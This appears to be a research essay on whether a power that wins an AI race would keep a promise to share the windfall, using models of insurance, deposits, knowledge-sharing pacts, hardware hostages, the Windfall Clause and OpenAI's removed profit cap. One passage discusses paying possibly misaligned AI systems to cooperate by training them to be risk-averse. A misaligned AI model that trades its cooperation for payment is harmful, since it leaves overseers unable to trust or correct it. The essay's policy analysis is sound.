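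That may be a good reason to sign a deal early, but it is not much of a reason to keep one. A winner deciding whether to share already has the windfall, and it faces the decision again every year. By then, it is no longer judging the extra resources from the starting point that made them seem unimportant. The part of the argument that still applies is the risk in the last row of the table. A power that expects a gain of 3 from a fair split has a lot to lose by gambling for another 0.255.

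### How the share changes with the size of the windfall

The effect of abundance on a winner depends on its risk aversion, γ, and on what default would cost it. Take a leader with a permanent lead that produces *Y* each year, and a laggard that produces nothing. Leaving the agreement costs the leader a fixed amount of utility, *F*, every year. Lasting disgrace might be such a cost. The leader pays as long as

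$$u\big((1-s)Y\big)\;\ge\;u(Y)-F.$$

With logarithmic utility, ln *Y* appears on both sides and cancels. The honored share is 1 − e^(−*F*), whatever the size of the windfall. For other values of γ, the leader is indifferent when

$$(1-s)^{1-\gamma}=1-(1-\gamma)\,F\,Y^{\gamma-1}.$$

If γ is below 1, the last term shrinks toward zero as *Y* grows, so 1 − *s* approaches 1 and the leader shares almost nothing. If γ is above 1, the right side grows without limit. The exponent on the left is negative in this case, so 1 − *s* must approach zero and the honored share approaches one.

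The next table sets *F* so that each leader would honor a share of 10% at today's output.

| Output compared with today | γ = ½ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 3.2% | 10% | 53% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 10% | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 0.3% | 10% | 99% |

The abundance argument works best in the last column, where γ is 2. Utility is then −1/*c*, which can never rise above zero. A leader with 1,000 units is so close to that limit that it would give up all but about nine of them to avoid even a modest disgrace. In the first column, the laggard's share collapses, but the laggard still receives about 32 times as much as before because output has grown so much.

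If ending the sharing would cost a leader a fixed proportion of its output, for example through lost trade, the largest share it would be willing to keep giving stays the same however much output grows.

Drexler's premise is a risk of failure, and the leader has more to lose from failure as the windfall grows. Suppose default fails with probability π and leaves the leader with *d* from then on. With logarithmic utility, the leader honors a share of up to 1 − (*d*/*Y*)^π. If π is 5% and *d* is half of today's joint output, this maximum rises from 3% at today's output to 32% after a thousandfold expansion. With γ at 2, it rises from 5% to 99%, and with γ at ½, it rises from 3% and levels off at about 10%.

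Drexler is right that abundance can make a leader with logarithmic utility more generous, if trying to take everything remains risky. After a thousandfold expansion, a 9% risk that the attempt fails is enough to support an even split. At a 0.5% risk the leader would share less than 4%, and at zero risk nothing. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that taking everything is risky. A decisive strategic advantage would undermine that assumption, and the AI progress that creates the windfall could also create such an advantage.

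### Why fast growth can weaken insurance

If the lead might be reversed, the leader also has a reason to share in exchange for insurance. Higher total income does not by itself make this arrangement easier to sustain. In a simple case with two possible incomes, Laczó proves that under constant relative risk aversion, the patience required for full insurance does not depend on average income. Multiplying both sides' incomes by a thousand would leave the required patience unchanged.

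A windfall that gave both sides the same extra amount would make insurance harder to sustain. Laczó shows that when total income is fixed, taking wealth away from everyone makes cooperation easier, so adding wealth makes it harder, as long as people mind a given risk more when they are poorer. In the earlier coin toss with logarithmic utility and a loser who gets 10% of the pie, an even split required a discount factor of at least 0.54. If each party also received an extra amount as large as the whole pie, whoever won, the threshold would rise to 0.87 because losing the toss would be less bad.

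Growth that continues from year to year affects insurance in yet another way. Let output grow by a factor *G* each year, and let a party consume a fraction *x*ₜ of it in year *t*. Measured from today and apart from constants, the utility it gets in that year is worth

$$\beta^t\,\frac{(G^t x_t)^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}=\left(\beta G^{1-\gamma}\right)^t\frac{x_t^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The party therefore behaves exactly as it would in an economy of constant size if its discount factor were β*G*^(1−γ). Alvarez and Jermann use this step to fit a growing economy into their model. When γ is above 1, growth makes the leader act as if it were less patient.

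In this example, the leader has γ = 2 and β = 0.95, the chance of a reversal is 1% per year, and the laggard can produce 5% of joint output alone, however large the total becomes. The leader's adjusted discount factor is 0.95/*G*. Substituting it into the earlier participation constraint gives the following shares.

| Yearly growth in output | Adjusted discount factor | Honored share |
|---|---|---|
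| None | 0.95 | 50% |
| 12% | 0.85 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.73 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.48 | 15% |
| 340% | 0.22 | 5% (no transfer) |

Drexler notes that the world economy has typically grown by around 3.5% a year, which is well within the range that allows an even split. But at that rate, a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years. It would take 26 years at 30% growth and 10 years if output doubled annually. Growth fast enough to fit the abundance argument would therefore also reduce the share that insurance supports.

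The leader has little reason to give up resources now for protection later, because even the losing side will soon be rich. If output doubles every year for ten years, the laggard's 5% share will be worth 51 times today's joint output. A leader with γ = 2 cares little about rising above that level.

The leader's willingness to share depends heavily on whether the laggard's economy would grow along with its own. If a laggard outside the deal stayed at today's level, falling behind would remain as bad as it is now, while sharing would be a smaller sacrifice for the leader each year. The same leader would then honor an equal split even if output doubled annually.

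Rapid growth prevents an even split only if it also lasts. If both sides knew that output would double in each of the next four years and then level off, they could sustain an even split from the start. With five or more doublings, the first leader would do better by leaving, so an even split in every year would fail.

Growth reduces the honored share less when it is uncertain. Suppose each year is equally likely to bring no growth or a doubling, regardless of past growth and of who is ahead. The adjusted discount factor is then 0.71, the average of 0.95 and 0.475, and the honored share is 31%. With steady growth of 50%, the average of the two rates, the honored share would be 24%. The leader worries most about falling behind in a year without growth, so the chance of such a year keeps insurance valuable.

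With logarithmic utility, growth does not affect the share the leader would honor, which is 28% in this example. *Intergenerational Insurance* (Lancia, Russo and Worrall, 2024) uses this property to study how successive generations could insure one another in an economy that grows at random rates. In its model, the young can refuse to support the old, as an AI leader can refuse to support a laggard. Logarithmic utility gives the underlying problem the same form in every period, even as output changes.

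When γ is below 1, growth makes the leader more patient, because most of its total utility comes from a richer future. With γ at ½, the leader transfers nothing if output is constant, lets the laggard consume about 9% of output if growth is 5% a year, and keeps to an even split if growth is 10%. If growth is above about 11%, total future utility is infinite and the comparison is undefined.

Whether abundance encourages sharing therefore depends on the leader's reason for sharing and on the leader's γ. When γ is above 1, a larger windfall makes a fixed penalty more effective, but faster growth makes insurance less attractive. When γ is below 1, both effects are reversed.

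### Aims that scale with resources

A single γ probably won't describe a state or its leaders, because some of their wants are easier to satisfy than others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the richest actors will spend most of their resources on the aims that satiate most slowly. Someone who already has every comfort, for example, will turn to projects that could always be larger.

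These projects need not be altruistic. Forethought mentions people who would value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or who would collect galaxies for their own sake. It also offers some weak evidence against expecting wealth to make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But these figures cover voluntary giving, so they are little help in predicting how billionaires would respond to a penalty for keeping everything.

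Even a weak interest in such projects can eventually defeat the abundance argument. Suppose a leader with a permanent lead gets utility of −1/*c* from spending *c* on its own needs, and a constant 1/10,000 from each unit it spends on an aim that scales with resources. It will spend nothing on that aim until it has 100 units, then spend everything above 100 on it. As before, the fixed penalty for default supports a share of 10% at today's output of 1.

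After a hundredfold expansion, this leader would honor a share of 92%, and after a thousandfold expansion, 97%. After a ten-thousandfold expansion, the share would be only 11%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it to about 1%. The leader's marginal utility stops falling once its own needs are met, so it will pay at most about 1,100 units to avoid the fixed cost. That amount would still be a fortune by today's standards, but the laggard would have almost no say in how the two sides used the windfall.

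A firm, like a state that wants to spread its values as far as possible, may have a low γ from the start. Shareholders who own many other stocks have reason to want the firm to maximize expected profit, which means a γ near zero. Its managers may be more cautious because their jobs and reputations depend on this one firm.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats linear preferences as reasonably likely and describes another way that people with such preferences could gain from a deal. If a million people each spend their resources on something that only they value, they could all do better by jointly funding something that everyone values, even if each values it a thousand times less, because each would get a million times as much of it. With two equal powers, each would get only twice as much, so the common project must be worth more than half as much to each power as its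 own project. Such a deal also needs enforcement, since each power would prefer to let the other pay.

Developers could choose γ for an AI system. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that payments of around 10 cents a day could persuade them to cooperate if their goals turned out to be misaligned. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) finds that training can instill this attitude. One of its example agents would choose $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, but would choose a 75% chance of $600 over $5 for certain. Its utility has a ceiling, as it does for a leader with γ at 2, so a modest payment can outweigh the prospect of enormous gains, whereas a risk-neutral AI would demand too much. A power could in principle leave its sharing decisions to a system like this, but its rival would have to trust that power not to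 retrain the system after winning.

### Rank and security

Some of the things that leaders compete for do not become more plentiful as output grows. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who become much richer will still work hard for more. He is responding to an earlier version of the abundance argument, in which Drexler expected nanotechnology to leave people with "enough". Hanson adds that nations with less energy, fewer raw materials or worse designs would still be relatively poor and would struggle to escape that status.

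Drexler partly answers this by arguing that growth can end poverty while preserving everyone's relative position. In the example from his talk, billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. If a leader only wants to come first, it loses little by sharing, since it can give away 49% of output and still be ahead. If it wants to be as far ahead as possible, each unit it gives up shrinks its lead twice, because the leader has less and its rival has more. If it values only its percentage of the total, the size of the total doesn't affect its decision.

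Military power depends on relative resources too. If a side's chance of winning a war equaled its share of total resources, a leader that reduced its share from 95% to half would cut its chance of winning from 95% to 50%, however large the total had become. Fearon's declining states also worry about losing power, but here the leader would cause its own decline by keeping its promise. Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem, but believes defenses could become good enough that one side's wealth would not threaten the other.

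Such defenses would remove one reason to hoard, but they could also protect a leader that had stopped sharing. The abundance argument depends on a generous leader being safe and a greedy one being in danger, and most defensive technology would protect either one. It might stop the leader from seizing what the laggard already owns, but most of a thousandfold windfall would consist of resources that nobody owns yet. A well-defended leader could claim those with little fear of losing them.

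## Paying in capability or in advance

Rivals can rely less on a future winner's goodwill by changing what they transfer or when they transfer it. A leader could share knowledge, which the laggard keeps and could use to rejoin the race. Or both sides could give up control of something valuable before either has won.

### Knowledge in exchange for staying out of the race

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader in AI shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

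In the model, two states each have a stock of knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts some number of units ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which has a fixed chance of yielding one new unit. A unit that only the leader has is worth twice as much to it as one that both have. Research can also cause an accident that harms both sides. The game ends when a state reaches "transformative AI". From then on, that state receives a benefit in every period and the other suffers a loss. Nobody knows how far away transformative AI is, but each discovery at the frontier has the same chance of reaching it.

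Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it passes one older unit of knowledge to the laggard, so the gap between them stays constant. It shares nothing after the discovery that reaches the milestone. If the leader fails to share before then, or the laggard does research, the pact ends for good and the race resumes. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, while the leader is sure to reach the milestone first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

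### A gap neither too large nor too small

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the pact to avoid a race works only if the leader is exactly two units ahead. The discount factor is 0.95, research succeeds 40% of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten reaches the milestone. The winner then gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4, measured in units of the cost of one period's research. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following results.

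| Leader's head start | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from sharing instead of racing | Laggard's gain from staying out instead of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 35% | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 units | 24% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 units | 17% | −0.5 | 5.8 |

A laggard one unit behind has chances in a race that are too good to give up, while a leader three units ahead is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

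Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. If losing the race lowered the payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would stay out even when just one unit behind, but the leader would not fear losing enough to share, whatever the gap.

The risk of accidents gives the leader a reason to share even if it faces no threat of being overtaken. In the example, each side's research does expected damage of 0.25 per period to both sides. If the expected damage were 0.45 or more, the leader would keep sharing no matter how far ahead it was, just to keep the laggard from experimenting. A leader that took the dangers of AI seriously might therefore share with a rival that had no real hope of catching up, as long as that rival could still do harm by trying.

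### Why cash unravels

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and then race. The problem with regular payments is that the gap grows while the laggard sits idle.

Suppose the laggard would give up racing for good once it was five units behind. At that point the leader can stop paying, since the laggard won't respond by racing. A laggard that is four units behind knows that one more discovery by the leader will end its payments, so it would rather race now, while it still has some chance. The leader expects this, so it has no reason to pay at a gap of four either. The same reasoning applies at three, two and one, so the deal never starts.

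Shared knowledge avoids this because it moves the laggard forward whenever the leader advances, so the laggard's threat to resume racing is as strong after fifty discoveries as it was at the start. In terms of the earlier calculations, the pact keeps the chance of a reversal from shrinking.

Stafford and Trager find some cases in which paying cash works and sharing knowledge does not. The pace of discovery matters most. If research succeeds 40% of the time, the leader spends an average of 2.5 periods at each gap, so the laggard expects the payments to end soon. At a 5% success rate, the average is 20 periods, and the laggard may prefer to collect the money. Knowledge sharing has the advantage when small discoveries come quickly but the milestone is probably a long way off. Fast AI progress fits the first condition, but it also makes a distant milestone less plausible.

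### Cheating in secret, and the nuclear precedent

A pact about knowledge is hard to check because each side can hide what it knows, so Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret while still receiving help. The laggard cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research. The pact can still hold, for example when accidents are likely or the milestone is distant enough that secret research isn't worthwhile.

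In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader has to hand over one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but bad luck may end the pact. A leader that has made no discoveries for a while can run out of things the laggard doesn't already know, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected that they would be giving up a great deal for nothing, and some of them could have built one within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the treaty that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 obliged its members to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons,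 and nine have done so.

Researchers disagree about how much of this restraint the bargain explains. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program. Some allies of the superpowers also had security guarantees. Still, Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some states to join, after India's 1974 test led most suppliers to insist on membership in such agreements.

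The treaty gave reactors and expertise to the countries that held back from building bombs, but it left the bombs with the states that already had them. The model's pact has the same limitation. It can keep a leader sharing until the leader reaches transformative AI, but the leader then stops sharing and keeps the windfall. In the example, the laggard loses 4 per period forever after that. It still accepts the pact because a race would probably end the same way and leave it worse off.

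### Growing in step

To share the windfall as well, the two sides would have to prevent any milestone from ending the game. Forethought suggests that they agree to grow in proportion, so that neither ever gains a decisive advantage. If one side grew too fast or tried to grab more than its share, the other would retaliate while the breach was still small. Cooperation can last under three conditions:

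- Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
- Growth is balanced so that no single breach can be decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

Forethought compares this to the SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals, which relied on satellites and on-site inspections. The comparison is encouraging for the first condition but less so for the second. A few hidden missiles would not have let either superpower defeat the other, whereas Forethought worries that one side could quite easily build up in secret the technology for a decisive advantage.

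Even imperfect monitoring could deter such an attempt. In Forethought's earlier example, an even split gives each side 5,000 units and a decisive advantage gives its holder 10,000. The table shows how likely a secret project must be to succeed before a side would prefer it to the even split. In the middle column, a side that gets caught ends up with 1 unit. In the last column, getting caught only ends the deal, and the two sides return to an even race.

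| Utility function | Caught and left with 1 unit | Caught and back to an even race |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 92% | 85% |
| Square root | 70% | 41% |
| Linear | 50% | any chance |

With logarithmic utility, inspectors who caught one secret project in six would be enough to deter cheating, even if the only consequence was a return to racing. That consequence would not deter a side with linear utility, which wants as many resources as possible. Such a side would be deterred only if it expected failure to ruin it, so its rival must be able to retaliate severely after discovering the project.

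Growing in step also requires the side in front to slow down or hand something over. Aarne and Petrie (2025) list several ways to do this in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in guarantees about how they operate. States could limit the size of models or the total computing power in data centers, but one side could still pull ahead with better algorithms. They could also share access to leading models. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a state could run a rival's model privately on its own secured chips without being able to copy it, and the rival could not withdraw it later. The leader would then have shared its current model for good, but access to the next one would again depend on its willingness to share, unless the chips were built to run only shared models. Aarne and Petrie think that would be difficult without a trusted third party.

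They also expect that a leader would much rather promise not to threaten its rival's security, for instance by leaving the rival's nuclear deterrent intact, than promise to stay level with the rival. A laggard that accepted the weaker promise could later face a far stronger economy and technologies that nobody had foreseen, so it has reason to demand balanced growth early, while it still has leverage.

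### Holding something hostage

If the two sides can't stay level, each can still give the other collateral. Suppose a leader with a permanent lead produces 20% of its output in data centers on the laggard's territory, and the laggard will seize them if the leader stops sharing. By the earlier rule for permanent penalties, the leader will pay up to 20% of its output every year to avoid losing them.

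But the laggard could seize the data centers even if the leader had kept its word. Suppose the laggard could get only a quarter as much out of them as the leader does, perhaps because it lacks the models or the spare parts. Seizing them would then give it 5% of the leader's output, so it will leave them alone as long as it receives at least that much, and any share between 5% and 20% is self-enforcing. If the laggard could run the data centers as well as the leader, only a share of exactly 20% would hold, and the leader would be no better off than if it had given them away. Data centers therefore make a good hostage when they are worth much more to the leader than to the laggard.

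Computing hardware also ages. If the leader could replace the lost capacity at home within five years, the same data centers would support a share of only about 5% under logarithmic utility. A leader pulling ahead could also quietly stop sending new chips abroad, so the laggard would have to treat a missed delivery as a breach.

Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each bloc keeps its hardware on its own territory. Chips would need an operating license to keep running, and each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. This ability is meant to let a lagging state press the leader to slow down or share technology, though they don't expect anyone to use it regularly. It works only if the leader has no large stock of chips outside the scheme, so the laggard would need to know about nearly every advanced chip the leader made.

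### Who keeps the assets after a breach

Shared assets can strengthen or weaken a deal, depending on who gets them when it ends. Ligon and colleagues make this point about villages where households can store grain or invest. Stores that a household forfeits by defaulting act as a bond, like the common granary in Ábrahám and Laczó's model, while stores it keeps leave it better off after a default.

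The coin toss shows how large the difference can be. With square-root utility and β = 0.5, the winner of each toss would give up 36% of the pie. Now suppose 10% of the pie comes every period from an asset the two parties own jointly, and the toss decides who gets the other 90%.

| What happens to the asset after a breach | What the loser consumes under the best deal |
|---|---|
| The party that broke the deal forfeits it | 49% |
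| The two parties divide it equally | 16% |
| The party that broke the deal keeps it | no deal holds |

An asset that yields a tenth of output can thus bring the parties almost to an even split or leave them with nothing. AI rivals who built data centers together would have to agree on who would control them if the arrangement broke down, and physical possession would probably matter more than the contract. Ligon and colleagues find that the best arrangement tends to place assets with households unlikely to be tempted to leave. For the two powers, this favors putting joint projects in the territory of the side less likely to win.

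The earlier *Mutual Insurance, Individual Savings, and Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2000) shows that better ways to store wealth can leave both sides better or worse off, for the same reason. The parties can also make payments before they know who will be lucky. When each can store wealth on its own, they need such payments only in the first period, because they can later achieve the same effect through how they divide their stores.

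*Using Ex Ante Payments in Self-Enforcing Risk-Sharing Contracts* examines two parties who can pay in advance in every period, and finds that the less a party expects to gain from the relationship, the more it should pay up front. In an AI race, the favorite usually has less to gain from insurance, so it should make the larger up-front payment. It may well refuse, but refusing would give its rival information about whether its promise to share is reliable.

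### How much a deposit can do

Suppose an outsider whom both sides trust could hold their deposits. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, works out what this would achieve. In his model, an insurer collects a deposit before anyone knows who will do well. A lucky party that refuses to pay loses its deposit, so it has less to gain by leaving. Let *f* be the deposit, *y*_H the high income and *ȳ* the average income. Full insurance is possible if

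$$\frac{u(\bar y)}{1-\beta}\;\ge\;u(y_H-f)+\beta V_{\text{aut}}.$$

This is the earlier test for an even split, except that a party that leaves keeps only *y*_H − *f*. A deposit too small to satisfy the inequality still improves the insurance. In the original coin toss with β at 0.5, a deposit of about 16% of the pie in each period would be enough to sustain an even split.

Someone who may end up with nothing has nothing to deposit before the toss. Karaivanov notes that the largest feasible deposit may be no more than the lowest possible income. If the loser of the toss is sure of 10% of the total, and both parties deposit all of that, an even split requires a discount factor of about 0.72 instead of 0.76, a modest improvement given that each party has handed over its entire guaranteed income.

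Deposits also don't address the earlier problem of parties hiding their luck. A party pays the same deposit whether it later does well or badly, so the deposit gives it no reason to report its luck truthfully.

### Insurance from someone else

Like Krueger and Uhlig's insurers, a trustworthy outsider would also let the parties do without each other. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, use this idea to argue that concern for reputation alone does not explain why small countries repay foreign loans. If a country can default and put the payment into an account abroad that pays out in bad years, losing access to its old lenders is no punishment. They conclude that lending must depend on direct sanctions.

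The argument also works in the coin toss. A party that has just won and owes its rival 36% of the pie could deposit that 36% with an outside insurer instead of giving it to the rival. At β = 0.5, an account whose interest exactly compensates for waiting doubles in value every period, so the deposit earns another 36% each period while the original amount stays in place. With those earnings, the insurer can pay the party 72% of the pie when it loses and nothing when it wins.

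| | Keeps the deal with its rival | Defaults and deposits the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption now | 64% | 64% |
| Later, after a win | 64% | 100% |
| Later, after a loss | 36% | 72% |

The party gives up the same amount today and is better off in every later period. Its rival can foresee this, so the rival won't help the party in the first place. Ligon and colleagues acknowledge that such an account would undo any insurance between households that faced no other penalty, though they consider such accounts unrealistic in most villages.

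Kletzer and Wright reply that Bulow and Rogoff assume the new insurer can commit to paying out, even though the debtor cannot commit to repaying. If no one can commit, the insurer is also tempted to break its promise. When the party in the example next loses, the insurer owes it 72% of the pie and would do better to keep the money.

The defaulting country could look for a new lender who pays first. Kletzer and Wright show why this fails as well. When repayment to the new lender falls due, the original lender can offer to resume business in return for a smaller payment. The country accepts because it can't bind itself to refuse, and the new lender gets nothing. Potential lenders foresee this, so none of them lends to a country that has defaulted on someone else. Kletzer and Wright describe this as cheating a cheater and cite evidence of it among medieval Maghribi merchants. Reputation alone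 can therefore support lending after all.

Which argument applies depends on whether a defaulter can save safely. A small country can use a larger country's banks and courts. A power leading in AI would have as much trouble finding a safe bank as finding an outside insurer, and a rival that gained a decisive advantage could take any savings the leading power kept at home. This favors Kletzer and Wright. But the scarcity of safe places to save also makes escrow harder to arrange, and a neutral party strong enough to hold both sides' deposits could probably also sell the winner insurance.

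### Wealth that does not exist yet

The most basic limit on advance payment is that escrow cannot hold wealth nobody owns yet, as Forethought points out. In its example, each power has 10 units today, and the winner will have 10,000. If each deposits half of what it has and the holder gives both deposits to the loser, the loser ends up with 11 units instead of 1. The 10 units paid are 0.1% of the winner's 10,000.

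Even so, the deposit helps more than it appears to if the loser would otherwise be destitute. With logarithmic utility, it raises each side's expected utility before the race from 2 to about 2.5, which is 30% of the gain from an even split. With square-root utility, it delivers only about 6% of the gain from an even split. The deposit can keep a defeated power from ruin without giving it a substantial part in the future.

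A deposit would keep pace with the windfall if it consisted of assets that gain value as the windfall grows. Forethought discusses private bets on resources in space, where much depends on how ownership is assigned. If governments auction the resources, money set aside today can buy a proportionate amount later. But if they give everyone a free allotment, today's savings may shrink to a tiny part of total wealth, and only a promise of future income would be large enough to matter.

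Shares in the other side's AI companies would also grow in value with the windfall. Suppose each power owns 10% of the other's economy, and one of them becomes 100 times richer. If the leader cancels its rival's shares, it saves 10% of its output, while the shares the rival can cancel in return are worth only 0.1% of the leader's output. Cross-shareholdings therefore stop deterring the leader once the windfall makes them valuable, unless someone other than its government decides who owns what.

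The two sides could instead add to their deposits as they grow, so that neither has to hand over wealth it does not have. Fast growth makes this harder. If output doubles every year, a deposit worth 20% of last year's output is worth only 10% of this year's, and will be worth 5% of next year's if the leader stops adding to it.

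## Legal promises, outside enforcers and AI enforcers

Deposits and hostages let rivals back a promise with things they already own. An outside enforcer would instead use force to make them keep it. A state, for example, can seize the assets of a company that breaks a contract. Great powers have no such enforcer, though some researchers hope that AI systems could become one.

### The Windfall Clause

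*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known proposal for a legal promise to share AI profits. AI firms would commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, and would make this commitment before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount a firm owed would depend on its profits relative to gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket.

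| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. A firm whose profits reached 20% of gross world product would owe about a third of them.

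Signing in 2019 would have had a low expected cost. For a firm with a 1% chance of reaching such profits and then owing the same amount every year, O'Keefe and colleagues put that cost at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost makes the clause lawful for American companies, because courts judge a decision by what managers could expect when they made it. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, it gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options from which he later made more than $5.3 billion. The grant was still reasonable, because nobody could have counted on that outcome.

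The clause is cheap to sign because a windfall is unlikely, but the firm has to decide whether to pay after the windfall has arrived, when paying costs $488 billion a year. If a court that finds a breach orders the firm to pay only what it owed, a firm with a 10% chance of winning in court would save an average of $49 billion a year by defaulting, before legal fees. To deter that firm, the court would have to order it to pay at least 11% more than it owed. If the firm's chance of winning were 50%, the court would have to order twice the debt. O'Keefe and colleagues expect careful drafting to close many loopholes, but they concede that the clause probably cannot stop deliberate breaches by itself.

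A foreign rival would also have to worry about the firm's government. O'Keefe and colleagues say one of the clause's main advantages over taxation is that it can pay people in other countries. But they also suggest that the clause could release a firm from its pledge if taxes and donations together became too heavy. The firm's government could then raise taxes and keep the windfall at home without the firm breaking its pledge.

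### Models in which the winner always pays

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether firms would want to sign. They start from an earlier model of an AI race, in which each firm gives up some speed for safety. The fastest firm wins a prize worth 1, and the less safety it has chosen, the more likely a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, a firm that loses the race gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with a disaster. When all firms know one another's capabilities, the winner's probability of avoiding disaster is

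$$\text{safety}=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the winner's advantage in capability over the runner-up. Firms take more risks when the race is close and when they hate losing.

Under the clause, the winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Firms value these donations too, though less than money of their own. Let *d* measure how bad a firm finds it when the prize goes to good causes, on the same scale as *e*. The clause then affects safety as if *e* had fallen to

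$$e'=e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

Suppose *e* is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2, so the race has a 40% chance of ending safely. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, that chance rises to 72%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous.

However, the payoffs in this model already include the donation, so the winner never decides whether to make it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the biggest worry is whether firms will believe one another's promises, since a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They instead test whether a firm would back out during the race, after learning how capable its rivals are, and find that it rarely would, because ending the clause would make a disaster more likely.

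That reason disappears once the race ends safely. In the example, the winner then gets 0.9 if it donates and 1 if it keeps everything. If its rivals expect it to keep everything, the clause does not change how they race, and the chance of a safe outcome falls back to 40%. The model therefore measures what firms would gain from a promise someone else could enforce.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies rivals deciding when to deploy a dangerous AI system. A catastrophe would hurt both no matter who caused it, so fearing a catastrophe does not make either side wait. Tan finds that sharing enough of the prize would remove the pressure to deploy too early. This, too, works only if each side expects the winner to share.

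### How OpenAI's profit cap ended

OpenAI once made a promise much like a windfall clause. When it set up a company controlled by its nonprofit, OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment and that the nonprofit would own everything above the caps. It negotiated a cap with each investor, expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and said it might update the arrangement as the world changed.

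The cap may have been due to loosen anyway. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, although OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and grow sixfold in ten.

In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would remove its caps on investors' returns. He wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI completed the change that October, giving investors ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion at the time. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025) puts the stake at 26% and says the foundation will receive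 more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. The nonprofit is then better off with its 26% stake if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Obsolete cites an estimate that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion if it built artificial general intelligence. The nonprofit would then have received about $30 trillion under the caps, but its 26% stake would be worth only about $8 trillion, not counting the additional shares. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in a windfall, the case the caps were meant for.

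Obsolete argues that investors would have cared about removing the caps only if they now saw a real chance of reaching them. If so, OpenAI's promise came under pressure because a windfall became more likely, as the theory suggests. SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring had failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. But that condition covered the whole restructuring, so it does not show how much the caps mattered to SoftBank. Altman's explanation could also be true, since investors with many AI companies to choose from can insist on better terms.

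The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have tried to block the plan in court. Instead, they negotiated conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these among them:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' interests.
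- A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.
- The nonprofit has access to the company's research and models.

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) adds that OpenAI will stay in California and use its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Neither state brought back a limit on investors' returns.

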